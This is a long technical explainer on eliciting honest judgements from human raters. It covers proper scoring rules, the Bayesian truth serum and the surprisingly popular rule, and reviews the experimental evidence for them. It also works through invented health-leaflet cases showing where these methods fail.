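| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 9 | −11 | 5 |
| 70% | 16 | −24 | 8 |
| 80% | 21 | −39 | 9 |
| 90% | 24 | −56 | 8 |
| 100% | 25 | −75 | 5 |

The honest report earns the most, and the same holds for any true probability $p$, because the average score works out as

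$$25-100\,p(1-p)-100\,(c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $c=p$. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Small exaggerations lower the average score only slightly. For example, someone who says 90% instead of 80% loses one point.

Instead of paying respondents for each point, the study gave $25 to the top 20% by score. A prize for top scorers can reward gambling. If a single item decided the prize and only a score of 25 points would win, the respondent in the example would never win by reporting 80% confidence, but would win 80% of the time by claiming certainty. With 50 items, the incentive to exaggerate is weaker.

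Attitudes to risk also distort the reports. A cautious person may understate their confidence to avoid the large penalties. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) describes how to measure this tendency and correct the answers for it. In its experiment on stock prices, the correction reduced inconsistencies between people's probabilities but did not remove them.

A team can use a proper scoring rule without knowing the truth about every item. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that the rule still works if there is only some chance of a check. If the team verifies one item in twenty, chosen at random after the raters have answered, every average in the table falls to a twentieth of its value, but honest answers still have the best average. Lehmann recommends scoring against the truth wherever it is available, because honesty is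 then a rater's best strategy regardless of what other raters do. Vote predictions are easier to score because the team can compare them with the actual votes.

### Paying for agreement

Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other doesn't require anyone to check the labels, but it can discourage raters from giving the most specific label they know. Lehmann describes an early example, a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

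Paying raters to match their peers makes a mistaken majority harder to catch. In the Philadelphia model, people who know that the answer is "no" expect 71% of the others to say yes. If the team pays for matches, these people will say yes too, and the team will lose the minority votes that would have exposed the error.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to pay for honest answers that nobody can verify. Raters vote and predict the vote, as they do for the surprisingly popular rule. Let $V_k$ be the share of votes for label $k$, and let $m_{ik}$ be the share that rater $i$ predicted. In the large-sample version, a rater who votes for $k$ scores

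$$\log\frac{V_k}{G_k}+\alpha\sum_j V_j\log\frac{m_{ij}}{V_j}$$

The first part, the information score, is positive if the rater's label is more common than predicted. $G_k$ is the geometric mean of all the predictions for that label (the exponential of their average logarithm). The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight $\alpha$ is positive and often 1.

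We can score two raters from the Philadelphia model, where two thirds vote yes. Yes voters predict 6/7 yes votes and no voters predict 5/7, so the geometric means are 0.807 for "yes" and 0.180 for "no". With $\alpha=1$ and natural logarithms, a yes voter scores

$$\log\frac{2/3}{0.807}+\tfrac23\log\frac{6/7}{2/3}+\tfrac13\log\frac{1/7}{1/3}=-0.191-0.115\approx-0.31$$

and a no voter scores

$$\log\frac{1/3}{0.180}+\tfrac23\log\frac{5/7}{2/3}+\tfrac13\log\frac{2/7}{1/3}=0.616-0.005\approx0.61$$

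There are two yes voters for every no voter, so the scores add up to zero. With $\alpha=1$ they always do.

The yes voter was honest and still lost points. What matters for the incentive is the score that raters can expect when they vote, before they know which answer is correct. If everyone else is honest, the expected information scores in this model are:

| | If the rater votes "yes" | If the rater votes "no" |
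|---|---|---|
| Rater who believes "yes" | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| Rater who believes "no" | −0.14 | +0.32 |

Both kinds of rater do best by voting for what they believe, because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. This is the same sample-of-one reasoning that Dawes defended.

For the result to hold, the group must be large, and the raters must share a prior, care only about their average earnings, and expect each other to answer honestly. The analyst need not know the prior. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to training language models, Prelec identified two situations in which the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero. One is when the vote shares are already public. The other is when people give the same answer for different reasons, so that a rater's own answer is little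 help in predicting anyone else's. A rater who predicts 0% for a label that someone chooses scores minus infinity, so the survey should limit predictions to a range such as 1% to 99%.

### Panels of three or more

Most labelling teams have only a few raters per item, and the serum can then reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters, using Prelec's formula for finite groups. A rater who has seen evidence for the first label, and expects 76% of others to have seen it too, averages −0.45 points for an honest vote and +0.30 for a false one. With so few votes, the formula must move the vote shares away from 0% and 100%. Even if the one remaining rater agrees, the adjusted share is only 67%, so the honest label looks less popular than predicted.

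Their own payment rule works for two labels and any number of raters from three upwards. To score rater $i$, pick two others, $j$ and $k$. Take $j$'s prediction of the yes share, $m_j$, and move it up if $i$ voted yes or down if $i$ voted no:

$$m'_i=m_j\pm\delta,\qquad \delta=\min(m_j,\,1-m_j)$$

The next step is to score both $m'_i$ and $i$'s own prediction $m_i$ as forecasts of $k$'s vote. A forecast $m$ earns $1-(1-m)^2$ if $k$ voted yes and $1-m^2$ if $k$ voted no. Because $i$'s vote determines how someone else's forecast is adjusted, a good adjustment requires an honest vote.

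Suppose a no voter on the Philadelphia question is paired with a yes voter who predicts 86%. Voting no lowers the forecast to 71%, and voting yes raises it to 100%. Knowing that the partner voted yes, the no voter thinks the third rater has a 73% chance of voting yes, so 71% is the better forecast. Averaged over all possible partners, a no voter earns 0.78 points for voting honestly and 0.71 for voting falsely, while a yes voter earns 0.86 and 0.84. At one dollar per point, honesty earns a no voter an extra 6 cents and a yes voter about 1 cent, which may be too little to motivate much effort.

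Scores under this rule stay between 0 and 2, so no rater can owe money and the team can set a budget in advance. The team can also score raters in groups of three and publish each group's votes immediately, though anyone who sees those votes can no longer make a vote prediction uninfluenced by them. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the approach to more than two labels.

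### Evidence that the payments change answers

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the original serum on people with a financial reason to lie. Workers on Mechanical Turk flipped a coin five times and earned one cent for each head they reported. In the control group of 2,032 people, 43% of reported flips were tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm would assess their truthfulness and that the top third would receive 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, which closed more than half of the gap between the control group's 43% and the 50% expected from honest reports.

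A second experiment paid workers one cent for every point they reported rolling on five dice, so they could earn more by inventing high numbers. One group read only the announcement, while another also saw the current score next to each option. Both groups reported more honestly than the controls, but the individual rolls reported by the two groups did not differ significantly. The announcement and the promised bonus may therefore explain most of the effect, with the formula adding little. Frank and colleagues did not tell workers how to calculate the score, in case someone exploited it, so workers had to trust that honesty would pay.

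These experiments concern deliberate lying about a fact each person knew, which is a different problem from careless or conformist rating. Surveys that ask people what they would pay for something are closer to ordinary judgement, and *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports promising results from them. It cites *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) as evidence that the serum worked better than asking respondents to swear an oath.

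Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules of this kind and calls the evidence for them limited and generally weak. He does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, mainly because people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. Simpler rules may do better, such as reciprocal scoring, which pays a group more the closer its median answer is to that of a separate group. In a trial with 1,284 people, participants who were told they would earn most by predicting the answers of skilled forecasters made more accurate forecasts than those with no such incentive. In labelling, however, reciprocal scoring would reward a wrong label if the reference group made the same mistake, as would any payment for agreement.

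Researchers use the serum despite these doubts. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants with the highest scores on its most subjective multiple-choice question.

### How raters could manipulate the result

Some raters care which label wins, and Prelec and colleagues warn that they can help their preferred label by predicting few votes for it. Suppose 12 of 20 raters (60%) vote yes and the average prediction for yes is 52%, so "yes" wins by 8 points. If three no voters who expect 40% yes votes claim to expect 99%, the average rises by almost 9 points and "no" becomes the surprisingly popular answer, although nobody has changed a vote. Using the median prediction instead limits the damage, because an extreme number counts no more than a moderate one on the same side of the median. Schoenebeck and Tao use medians in a voting rule that makes honesty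 an equilibrium without payments, provided that everyone knows how many voters favour each side regardless of the facts.

The truth serum discourages a lone manipulator because false predictions lose points. In this example, each of the three loses about 1.09 points on the prediction score. But their false predictions also make "no" more surprising, which gives every no voter an extra 0.61 points. Together, the eight no voters gain 1.6 points, which the yes voters lose, so they could make up the three's losses and still gain overall.

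Raters can also agree to skip the work. If all of them vote yes and predict 100%, the original serum pays everyone zero, the same as the average for honest raters. Witkowski and Parkes' rule pays everyone the maximum of 2 points, compared with the 1.6 to 1.7 that honest raters expect on the Philadelphia question. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes propose that the team fix the total payment, leave one random rater out of the scoring and give that person whatever the others did not earn. Raters then cannot raise their average payment by agreeing on an answer, but they still save effort.

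The picture-labelling game dealt with this by pairing strangers at random for each image and banning some words. A labelling team could likewise keep raters from knowing who else has the same item. It could also mix in items with known answers and pay for accuracy on those, so that raters who agreed to always say "yes" would earn less.

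## What tests with experts and lay people found

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule in seven studies, all on questions that came down to two possible answers, which they could check:

| Study | Raters | Items |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 51 MIT business students | 50 statements |
| State capitals | 32 Princeton students | the same 50 |
| State capitals | 33 members of the MIT community | the same 50 |
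| General knowledge | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 statements |
| Skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | 80 images |
| Art prices | 20 MIT graduate students | 90 works |
| Art prices | 20 art professionals | the same 90 |

The tests covered 490 items, counting a statement or artwork once for each group that judged it. Across these, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items with confidence ratings (290 by the paper's count), it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

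The advantage over the highest-confidence rule was not statistically significant (P < 0.13), although it was almost as large as the advantage over confidence weighting, which was significant (P = 0.01). Prelec and colleagues used a sign test, which considers only the items on which two rules disagree and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Suppose one rule makes ten fewer errors than another. If it is right on 13 of the 16 items on which they disagree, a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If it is right on 20 of 30, the figure is about 10%. The highest-confidence rule may have disagreed with the surprisingly popular rule on more items than confidence weighting did, and been right on some of them.

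The 490 items include only 300 different statements, images and artworks. A statement that misleads students at MIT will probably mislead students at Princeton too, so the three studies of state capitals are not independent tests. The evidence for the overall 21.3% is therefore somewhat weaker than its P value (below 0.0005) suggests.

Percentages of correct answers can also flatter a rule when one answer is much more common than the other. If 80% of artworks are cheap, a rule that always says "cheap" is right 80% of the time. Prelec and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa:

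$$\kappa=\frac{A-B}{1-B}$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct answers and $B$ is the share that a rule would get right if it gave each answer as often as it does now, but at random. The rule of always answering "cheap" has $A=B=80\%$, so its kappa is zero. The surprisingly popular rule had the highest kappa in all seven studies.

### State capitals and general knowledge

The rule made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge (P = 0.031).

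Prelec and colleagues used pilot surveys to choose the 80 general knowledge statements so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. In the pilots, the majority was wrong on 39, right on 39 and tied on 2. If it did equally badly in the main study, a 14% reduction in errors corrected only five or six labels.

The difficulty arose because respondents expected close votes. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general-knowledge statements, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The surprisingly popular rule can overturn a majority only if the actual vote falls between one half and the average prediction. If raters predict 55% "true" votes on average, the rule will overturn a "true" majority of 53% but accept one of 60%.

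For example, only 10% of the pilot respondents were right about whether Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. The rule could select the correct answer only if raters expected fewer than 10% to choose it. By contrast, in one of the capitals studies, 68% of respondents marked Seattle as the capital of Washington, but the average prediction was that 89% would, so the rule correctly selected "false".

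We can estimate how far the predictions moved the threshold in each study by putting the two sides' average predictions into the threshold formula derived earlier for the Philadelphia and Columbia models:

| Study | Label | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | "true" | 64% |
| General knowledge | "true" | 52% |
| Skin lesions | "malignant" | 62% |
| Art prices, students | "expensive" | 29% |
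| Art prices, professionals | "expensive" | 23% |

These figures are rough because they combine predictions from many items. They are least reliable for the skin lesions, where the dermatologists' predictions probably varied widely from image to image. But they show that the surprisingly popular rule was almost the same as a majority vote on general knowledge.

The subject matter may explain why. All fifty statements about capitals named the state's largest city, so anyone who knew the right answer could also guess what would mislead other people. Someone who knows that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique is less able to guess how others will answer. The general-knowledge study was also the only one to use Mechanical Turk, so the raters could be the cause instead.

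### Why the majority undervalued expensive art

Respondents in the art studies chose among four price ranges, two of them above $30,000. Both professionals and lay people favoured the lower two. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time.

An invented example shows how voting made this error worse. Suppose 20% of works are expensive, so the odds that a given work is expensive are 1 to 4. Two professionals each form an impression of the picture that is three times as likely for an expensive work as for a cheap one. Each multiplies the odds by 3, gets 3 to 4, and votes "cheap". If they pooled their impressions, they would multiply the odds by 3 twice and get 9 to 4 in favour of "expensive". The vote goes wrong because both professionals factor in the rarity of expensive works, which should count only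 once.

If each of 20 professionals independently had a 30% chance of saying "expensive", at least 11 of them would say it less than 2% of the time. The actual figure of 10% is higher, presumably because some $100,000 works are easier to recognise than others.

The professionals' predictions reflected this caution. Those who thought a work cheap expected on average that 14% of their colleagues would call it expensive, so even a modest number of "expensive" votes was surprising. The rule therefore chose "expensive" once about 25% of the votes were for it, close to the 23% and 29% in the table above. In the example with 20 professionals, six votes would be enough, and the work would get six or more 58% of the time. A cheap work that each professional has a 10% chance of calling expensive would get six or more only about 1% of the time.

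The rule removed the bias towards low prices in both groups. It also told expensive works from cheap ones about as well as the best individuals in each group. It did so for the students even though only 5 of the 20 gave estimates that rose significantly with the actual price, compared with 14 of the 20 professionals.

A team that already knew the prices of a sample of works could make a similar correction without asking for predictions. It would find the share of "expensive" votes that best separates the two price ranges in that sample, then use that threshold for the remaining works. The predictions are more useful when no such sample exists or when the right threshold varies from item to item.

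### What the dermatologists' results support

The 25 dermatologists had an average of 10.5 years of experience. Biopsies had shown whether each lesion was benign or malignant. Twelve dermatologists saw 40 benign and 20 malignant lesions, and the other 13 saw 20 benign and 40 malignant. There were 80 images in total, so 40 must have appeared in both surveys and received up to 25 opinions each, while the other 40 received at most 12 or 13.

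The surprisingly popular rule did best in this study too, but Scientific American reported that the difference was not statistically significant. The magazine suggested that the group's range of knowledge was narrow because all the participants were experts. The rule needs some raters who know something the others don't and realise it.

The result is therefore consistent with better diagnosis but does not establish it. The 35.8% reduction in errors combines the dermatologists with people who answered questions about state capitals and general knowledge, so it is not an estimate for dermatologists alone. The images also differed from a clinic's ordinary caseload, since an expert had selected them for quality from online collections and half of the lesions were malignant. Dermatologists might vote and predict their peers' votes differently in a clinic where few lesions are malignant.

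### How many items a test needs

A small study can miss a real improvement. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies, each with 50 questions and 30 ideal raters who behaved exactly as the theory assumes. The surprisingly popular rule was significantly better than a majority vote in 392 of them, and the majority vote was never significantly better. A single study of this size would therefore have only about a 40% chance of detecting the advantage, even with ideal raters.

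A majority vote was already right on 86% of the simulated questions, which left about seven errors in 50 questions for any other rule to correct. To reach significance on the paired t-test that Prelec and colleagues used, the surprisingly popular rule had to correct at least four of those errors without making any new ones. If it made one new error, it had to correct all seven.

The real studies had an easier task in this respect because the majority was wrong on many of their items. Their percentages may therefore not apply to ordinary labelling. Halving the errors corrects 12 labels if the majority is wrong on 24 of 50 items, but only one if it is wrong on two of the 50.

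### Forecasts of games and elections

Predicting events that have not happened yet is a harder test of the rule than questions about state capitals or art prices, whose answers are already known. During the 2017 National Football League (NFL) season, researchers asked 100 new Mechanical Turk workers each week to pick the winners of that week's games, state their confidence, and predict how many others would agree. The rule did much worse with all the workers than with those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", a group of 12 to 33 people each week. Using only this group's answers, the rule picked 174 of 256 winners correctly, compared with 172.5 for a majority vote (a tie counts as half). The researchers decided to focus on this group after seeing the data, so the result needed a separate test.

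Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*. They tested people's knowledge of each subject instead of relying only on self-reports. Students predicted 216 NFL games from the 2018 season, Mechanical Turk workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US elections, and a group recruited mostly from online basketball and betting forums predicted 465 professional basketball games.

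| Forecasts | Raters | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | all students | 116.5 | 120 | 111 |
| 216 football games | top fifth on the knowledge test | 127.5 | 129 | 130 |
| 110 election races | all workers | 87 | 87.5 | 88 |
| 110 election races | "extremely knowledgeable" by their own account | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| 110 election races | perfect score on the knowledge test | 87.5 | 88 | 91 |
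| 465 basketball games | all participants | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 |

Among the students as a whole, the surprisingly popular rule did little better than chance. It did best among the basketball followers and in the two groups that had shown their knowledge in a test. The basketball followers answered an average of 12.6 of 19 test questions correctly, while ordinary students and Mechanical Turk workers averaged fewer than 4. Across the three groups where the rule did best, it made 534 correct forecasts out of 791 (67.5%), and a majority vote made 521.5 (65.9%).

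This is a small advantage, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They had planned to separate the basketball experts too, but too few people qualified, so they treated that study as somewhat exploratory. In the election forecasts, the rule did worse with self-declared experts than with everyone, so self-assessment was a poor way to choose raters there. In each study, the statistical models of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight beat all three ways of combining people's forecasts.

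The rule may improve forecasts less because a minority is less likely to know something that others don't. Nobody knows the result of a future game, and followers of the sport read much the same news. Some people who correctly pick an upset are just lucky. The rule can still help when a few people have noticed something that others have missed. Before a 2017 game between the Seattle Seahawks and the Philadelphia Eagles, the knowledgeable workers expected only 26% to pick Seattle, but 42% did, and Seattle won.

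### Larger sets of statements

Two larger datasets, which Wilkening, Martinie and Howe collected for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, provide a better comparison of the rules on questions with known answers. In one, 89 people judged the same kind of statements about the fifty state capitals that Prelec and colleagues had used. The other contains 500 true-or-false statements from school science, which appear to be the ones Martinie and colleagues used to test their weighting method. Its 459 participants judged 100 statements each, giving about 90 responses per statement.

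Zhang and colleagues reanalysed both datasets in 2025 to test a rule of their own. Their preprint, *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning*, counts the errors made by each method:

| Rule | Errors on 50 capitals | Errors on 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Average probability | 23 | 126 |
| Highest average confidence | 11 | 90 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
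| Knowledge-weighting | 3 | 98 |
| Surprisingly popular | 7 | 81 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rule | 2 | 79 |

The surprisingly popular rule made 71% fewer errors than a majority vote on capitals and 29% fewer on science. The science participants also came from Mechanical Turk, so recruiting there cannot by itself explain the poor result on general knowledge. Using confidence worked better on capitals than in the Philadelphia example, with fewer than half as many errors as a majority vote. On science, the surprisingly popular rule made only nine fewer errors than the highest-confidence rule, which needs no predictions.

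The methods that use predictions rank differently on different datasets, so a team choosing among them should compare them on its own items. Minimal pivoting and knowledge-weighting, which correct or reweight the average probability, beat the surprisingly popular rule on capitals but did worse on science. A version of knowledge-weighting designed to resist extreme answers made 15 errors on capitals, five times as many as the standard version.

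Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, raters predict the average probability that others will give to "true". The analyst averages these predictions separately for the people who said "true" and those who said "false", then picks the answer of the group whose average prediction was closer to the actual average. In their example, four people say "true" and predict an average of 75%, while two say "false" and predict 55%. The actual average is 60%, so the rule picks "false".

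The method works only if people who answer correctly also predict others' answers better. On the state capital questions, each additional percentage point of prediction accuracy was associated with a 0.8-point higher chance of answering correctly. Part of this link is automatic when most people are right, because people tend to expect others to agree with them. The 33 states where the largest city is not the capital provide more useful evidence. For those states, the link was weaker but still clear, at about 0.6 points, while confidence had no detectable relationship with answering correctly.

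Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people would trust this signal. About 800 participants estimated the probability that each statement about a capital was true, saw a hint based on earlier participants' answers, and then revised their estimates. Hints that favored the side whose members better predicted other people's answers improved the estimates more than hints that favored the majority's answer or the more confident side. The same hints helped less when the researchers presented them as coin flips, which suggests participants saw some value in the reason given.

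All of these tests used two-label questions. Apart from the ranking experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, the best source for other formats may be *SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of votes and predictions from 1,152 people about countries, films and paintings. In it, 720 people compared four options at a time and 432 compared five, so researchers can use it to test how well the methods work on longer lists.

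### Which items gain

The science statements came in five levels of difficulty, with 100 statements in each, so they show where the corrections occur:

| Difficulty | Majority vote errors | Surprisingly popular errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | 29 | 15 | −14 |
| 4 | 35 | 25 | −10 |
| 5 (hardest) | 32 | 27 | −5 |

On the easiest statements, the majority was nearly always right, and the rule made one more error than the majority did. The largest gain was at the middle level, where the majority was wrong on 29 statements and the rule on 15. Many people got these statements wrong, but enough others probably knew the answer, and realised it was not obvious, for the rule to correct the majority. The smaller gain at the hardest level may mean fewer people knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between accurate answers and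 accurate predictions was also weaker on the harder statements.

The method improved accuracy on state capitals and expensive artworks for similar reasons. Raters could predict the popular answer from the size of the city or the rarity of high prices, and some had evidence against it. On general knowledge questions, the majority was often wrong, but raters could not predict how others would vote. In the football forecasts by ordinary students, too few knew enough about the games for surprising votes to indicate knowledge.

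The professional groups fit the same pattern, though they included only 25 dermatologists and 20 art professionals. The art professionals shared a bias that they could predict in one another, and the rule corrected it. The dermatologists may have differed too little in knowledge for the rule to show a clear advantage. The later tests used students, sports followers and other lay people, so they don't show how often professionals' mistakes are ones their colleagues can foresee.

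## What happens when the raters share an error

The surprisingly popular rule can correct a mistake that most raters make, provided they foresee how popular the mistaken answer will be. The next four examples use invented numbers to show when this works and when it fails. In each, raters judge whether health leaflets are acceptable.

### A common belief that raters know about

A leaflet tells people to tilt their heads back during a nosebleed. The advice is wrong but widely believed, so 70% of the raters vote "acceptable", and they predict that 90% will do so. The other 30% know better and vote "unacceptable", but they have heard the advice often and predict 75% "acceptable" votes. The average prediction for "acceptable" is

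$$0.7\cdot90\%+0.3\cdot75\%=85.5\%$$

This is 15.5 points above the actual vote, so the rule correctly selects "unacceptable", as it does on the Philadelphia question. The informed raters don't have to predict the vote accurately. Any prediction above about 23% would give the same result, because the majority's predictions are so high.

### A misleading cue that raters don't notice

A second leaflet recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, but its professional layout and long list of references persuade 80% of the raters to vote "acceptable". None of the raters realises that the layout is influencing the others too, so they all expect a closer vote. On average, they predict that 65% will vote "acceptable". That label gets 15 points more than predicted, so the rule wrongly selects it.

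The raters may have reasoned perfectly well from what they believed. Suppose they think that 80% of raters would accept a sound leaflet and 45% would accept a faulty one, and that both kinds are equally common. Those who vote "acceptable" then give that label a probability of $0.80/(0.80+0.45)=64\%$ and predict 67% "acceptable" votes. The others give it a probability of 27% and predict 54%. The average prediction is

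$$0.8\cdot67.4\%+0.2\cdot54.3\%\approx65\%$$

The raters are right about most faulty leaflets, but this one's layout raises the "acceptable" vote from 45% to 80%, the share they expect for a sound leaflet. A sound leaflet would have produced the same votes, predictions and confidences, so no rule that uses only these replies can distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues' procedure, which works out the expected vote for each kind of leaflet from raters' confidence and predictions, would also select "acceptable".

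Raters may also share a wrong standard. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, imagines asking whether Picasso is better than Van Gogh. If people widely agreed that bluer paintings are better, their answers would show which painter used more blue. Likewise, if raters treat a professional layout as a sign of quality, their answers show how professional the leaflet looks, even if the guideline covers only medical accuracy.

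A shared error can skew raters' predictions in the same direction without affecting their votes. Armstrong imagines a headline that mocks Miss Australia for claiming a doctorate from "the nation's capital, Canberra". People who think the capital is Sydney assume she got the capital wrong, and people who know it is Canberra assume she lied about the doctorate. Nobody changes their answer, but everyone expects less clever people to start believing Canberra is the capital. If 30% of people say "Canberra" and the average prediction of that share rises from 20% to 35%, the rule switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

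A team can try to prevent shared errors by choosing raters who learned about the topic in different ways, as the economist Robin Hanson recommends in *Surprising Popularity* on Overcoming Bias. He also worries that paying raters for accurate vote predictions can reward a standard answer over a true one, much as paying them for agreement does.

Letting raters see each other's answers may not help when they share an error. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), participants made repeated estimates and could revise them after seeing their peers' answers. Groups whose first estimates were further off in a common direction later earned less and made larger errors, even after the analysis accounted for each person's initial bias and confidence. Participants in these groups also gave more weight to their peers' answers when revising.

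### Evidence that nobody has

Armstrong also imagines that the Australian Parliament and the Queen secretly move the capital to Melbourne. Nobody in the survey knows, so the few people who say "Melbourne" are no more numerous than if the plan had failed. The replies $R$ are then equally likely in both worlds, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{moved}\mid R)}{P(\text{not moved}\mid R)}=\frac{P(\text{moved})}{P(\text{not moved})}\cdot\frac{P(R\mid\text{moved})}{P(R\mid\text{not moved})}=\frac{P(\text{moved})}{P(\text{not moved})}$$

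The analyst has learned nothing from the survey about whether the capital moved. This holds for any method that uses only the raters' replies, including their confidence ratings and predictions.

Suppose a third leaflet relies on a clinical trial with fabricated data, and 85% of raters would accept it whether or not the data were real. Ideal raters who know this also predict 85%, so the prediction gap is zero. Real raters' predictions will be slightly off. If they average 83%, the rule selects "acceptable", and if they average 87%, it selects "unacceptable". "Unacceptable" is correct here, but the rule would have rejected a leaflet based on real data in the same way. Only new evidence, such as an inspection of the trial's records, can show whether the data are real.

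### A mistaken minority that knows it is outnumbered

A commenter on Armstrong's post wondered how well the rule would work on the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" People who believe in a fringe theory often know that most others reject it, while the majority may not know how many believers there are.

A fourth leaflet correctly says that homeopathy does not cure cancer. Ninety percent of the raters vote "acceptable" and predict that 97% will agree. The other 10% believe in homeopathy and vote "unacceptable", but they know that they are outnumbered and predict 90% "acceptable" votes. The average prediction is

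$$0.9\cdot97\%+0.1\cdot90\%=96.3\%$$

The actual vote is 6.3 points lower, so "unacceptable" is surprisingly popular and the rule overturns a correct majority.

Armstrong replied to a similar objection that the rule is "somewhat resilient" to irrational raters. If most people know about the conspiracy theorists, he argued, their theory won't be more popular than predicted. This requires the majority to know fairly precisely how common the theory is. Let $V$ be the majority's share of the votes and $m$ the share that its members predict for their own label. If the minority correctly predicts $V$, the rule overturns the majority when

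$$Vm+(1-V)V>V,\qquad\text{that is, when } m>V$$

Any overestimate by the majority of its own support is then enough to cause the error.

In practice, members of a small minority usually overestimate how many people agree with them. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, this false consensus effect is much stronger in minorities than in majorities. In one sample, 30% of students believed that aliens with advanced technology exist, and they thought about 60% of their peers agreed. This tendency makes it harder for a fringe answer to win. If the believers in homeopathy predicted 60% "acceptable" votes instead of 90%, the majority could predict up to 93% without its answer losing.

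But a tenth of the raters have little influence on the average prediction. If the majority predicts 97% "acceptable" votes, the rule fails unless the believers predict less than 27%, which would mean they expect nearly three quarters of the raters to reject the leaflet. The majority's predictions matter more, and people who have never met a believer in homeopathy may well predict close to 100%.

### What the theorem promises

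Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method finds the best answer given the available evidence, so the hidden cue and the fabricated trial are not counterexamples. The homeopathy example breaks the theorem's assumptions in another way. The theorem assumes ideal raters, who know what share of the votes a correct leaflet of this kind gets. If "acceptable" is correct and 90% vote for it, no ideal rater would predict more than 90%. The majority predicted 97%, so they don't know that share.

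McCoy and Prelec acknowledge that real people don't know these shares exactly and differ in their beliefs about them. They suggest extending their statistical model so that people with different evidence can also start from different priors. This would suit topics like homeopathy, where believers and sceptics disagree before they read the leaflet.

This reply successfully defends the theorem, but it is less useful to a labelling team, which sees the raters' replies and not whether their beliefs are accurate. The replies in the homeopathy example are exactly what ideal raters would give if the minority were right. Suppose that everyone would accept a sound leaflet and 90% would accept a faulty one, and that "acceptable" has a prior probability of 21/31. An "acceptable" voter's confidence is then

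$$\frac{\frac{21}{31}\cdot1}{\frac{21}{31}\cdot1+\frac{10}{31}\cdot0.9}=\frac{21}{21+9}=70\%$$

This rater predicts $0.7\cdot100\%+0.3\cdot90\%=97\%$ "acceptable" votes. Nobody would reject a sound leaflet, so those who vote "unacceptable" are certain it is faulty and predict 90%. The votes and predictions are the same as before, but now the 10% have found a real fault that the other raters missed.

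### Telling the cases apart without the ground truth

The four leaflets produce these results:

| Leaflet | Votes for the majority label | Average prediction | Prediction gap | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nosebleeds | 70% | 85.5% | −15.5 points | corrects the error |
| Wrong dose, professional layout | 80% | 65% | +15 points | confirms the error |
| Fabricated trial | 85% | about 85% | about 0 | depends on errors in the predictions |
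| Homeopathy | 90% | 96.3% | −6.3 points | overturns a correct label |

A negative gap can come from an informed minority or a mistaken one, and a positive gap from a correct majority or one misled by a cue nobody noticed. A gap near zero may mean that nobody has useful evidence, but it also occurs on easy items.

Confidence ratings allow a partial check. Ideal raters start from the same prior, so an analyst can work out the prior that each group's answers imply and see whether the two match. Suppose the raters who accept the homeopathy leaflet are 99% confident and those who reject it are 95% confident. Together with their predictions, these ratings imply that raters expect 97.1% "acceptable" votes for a sound leaflet and 89.6% for a faulty one. To recover each group's prior, the analyst divides its odds that the leaflet is acceptable by the factor by which its vote should have changed them.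 The majority's answers imply a prior of 99% for "acceptable" and the minority's imply 16%, so the groups don't share a prior and the theorem doesn't apply.

Well-informed minorities can fail this check too. Suppose people who say yes to the Philadelphia question are 80% confident and predict 90% yes votes, while those who say no are 99% confident and predict 60%. The implied priors for "yes" are 71% and 15%, which don't match even though the minority is right. A mismatch is therefore a reason to recheck an item, but it doesn't show which side is mistaken. The raters misled by the professional layout would pass the check, because they reason exactly as the theorem assumes.

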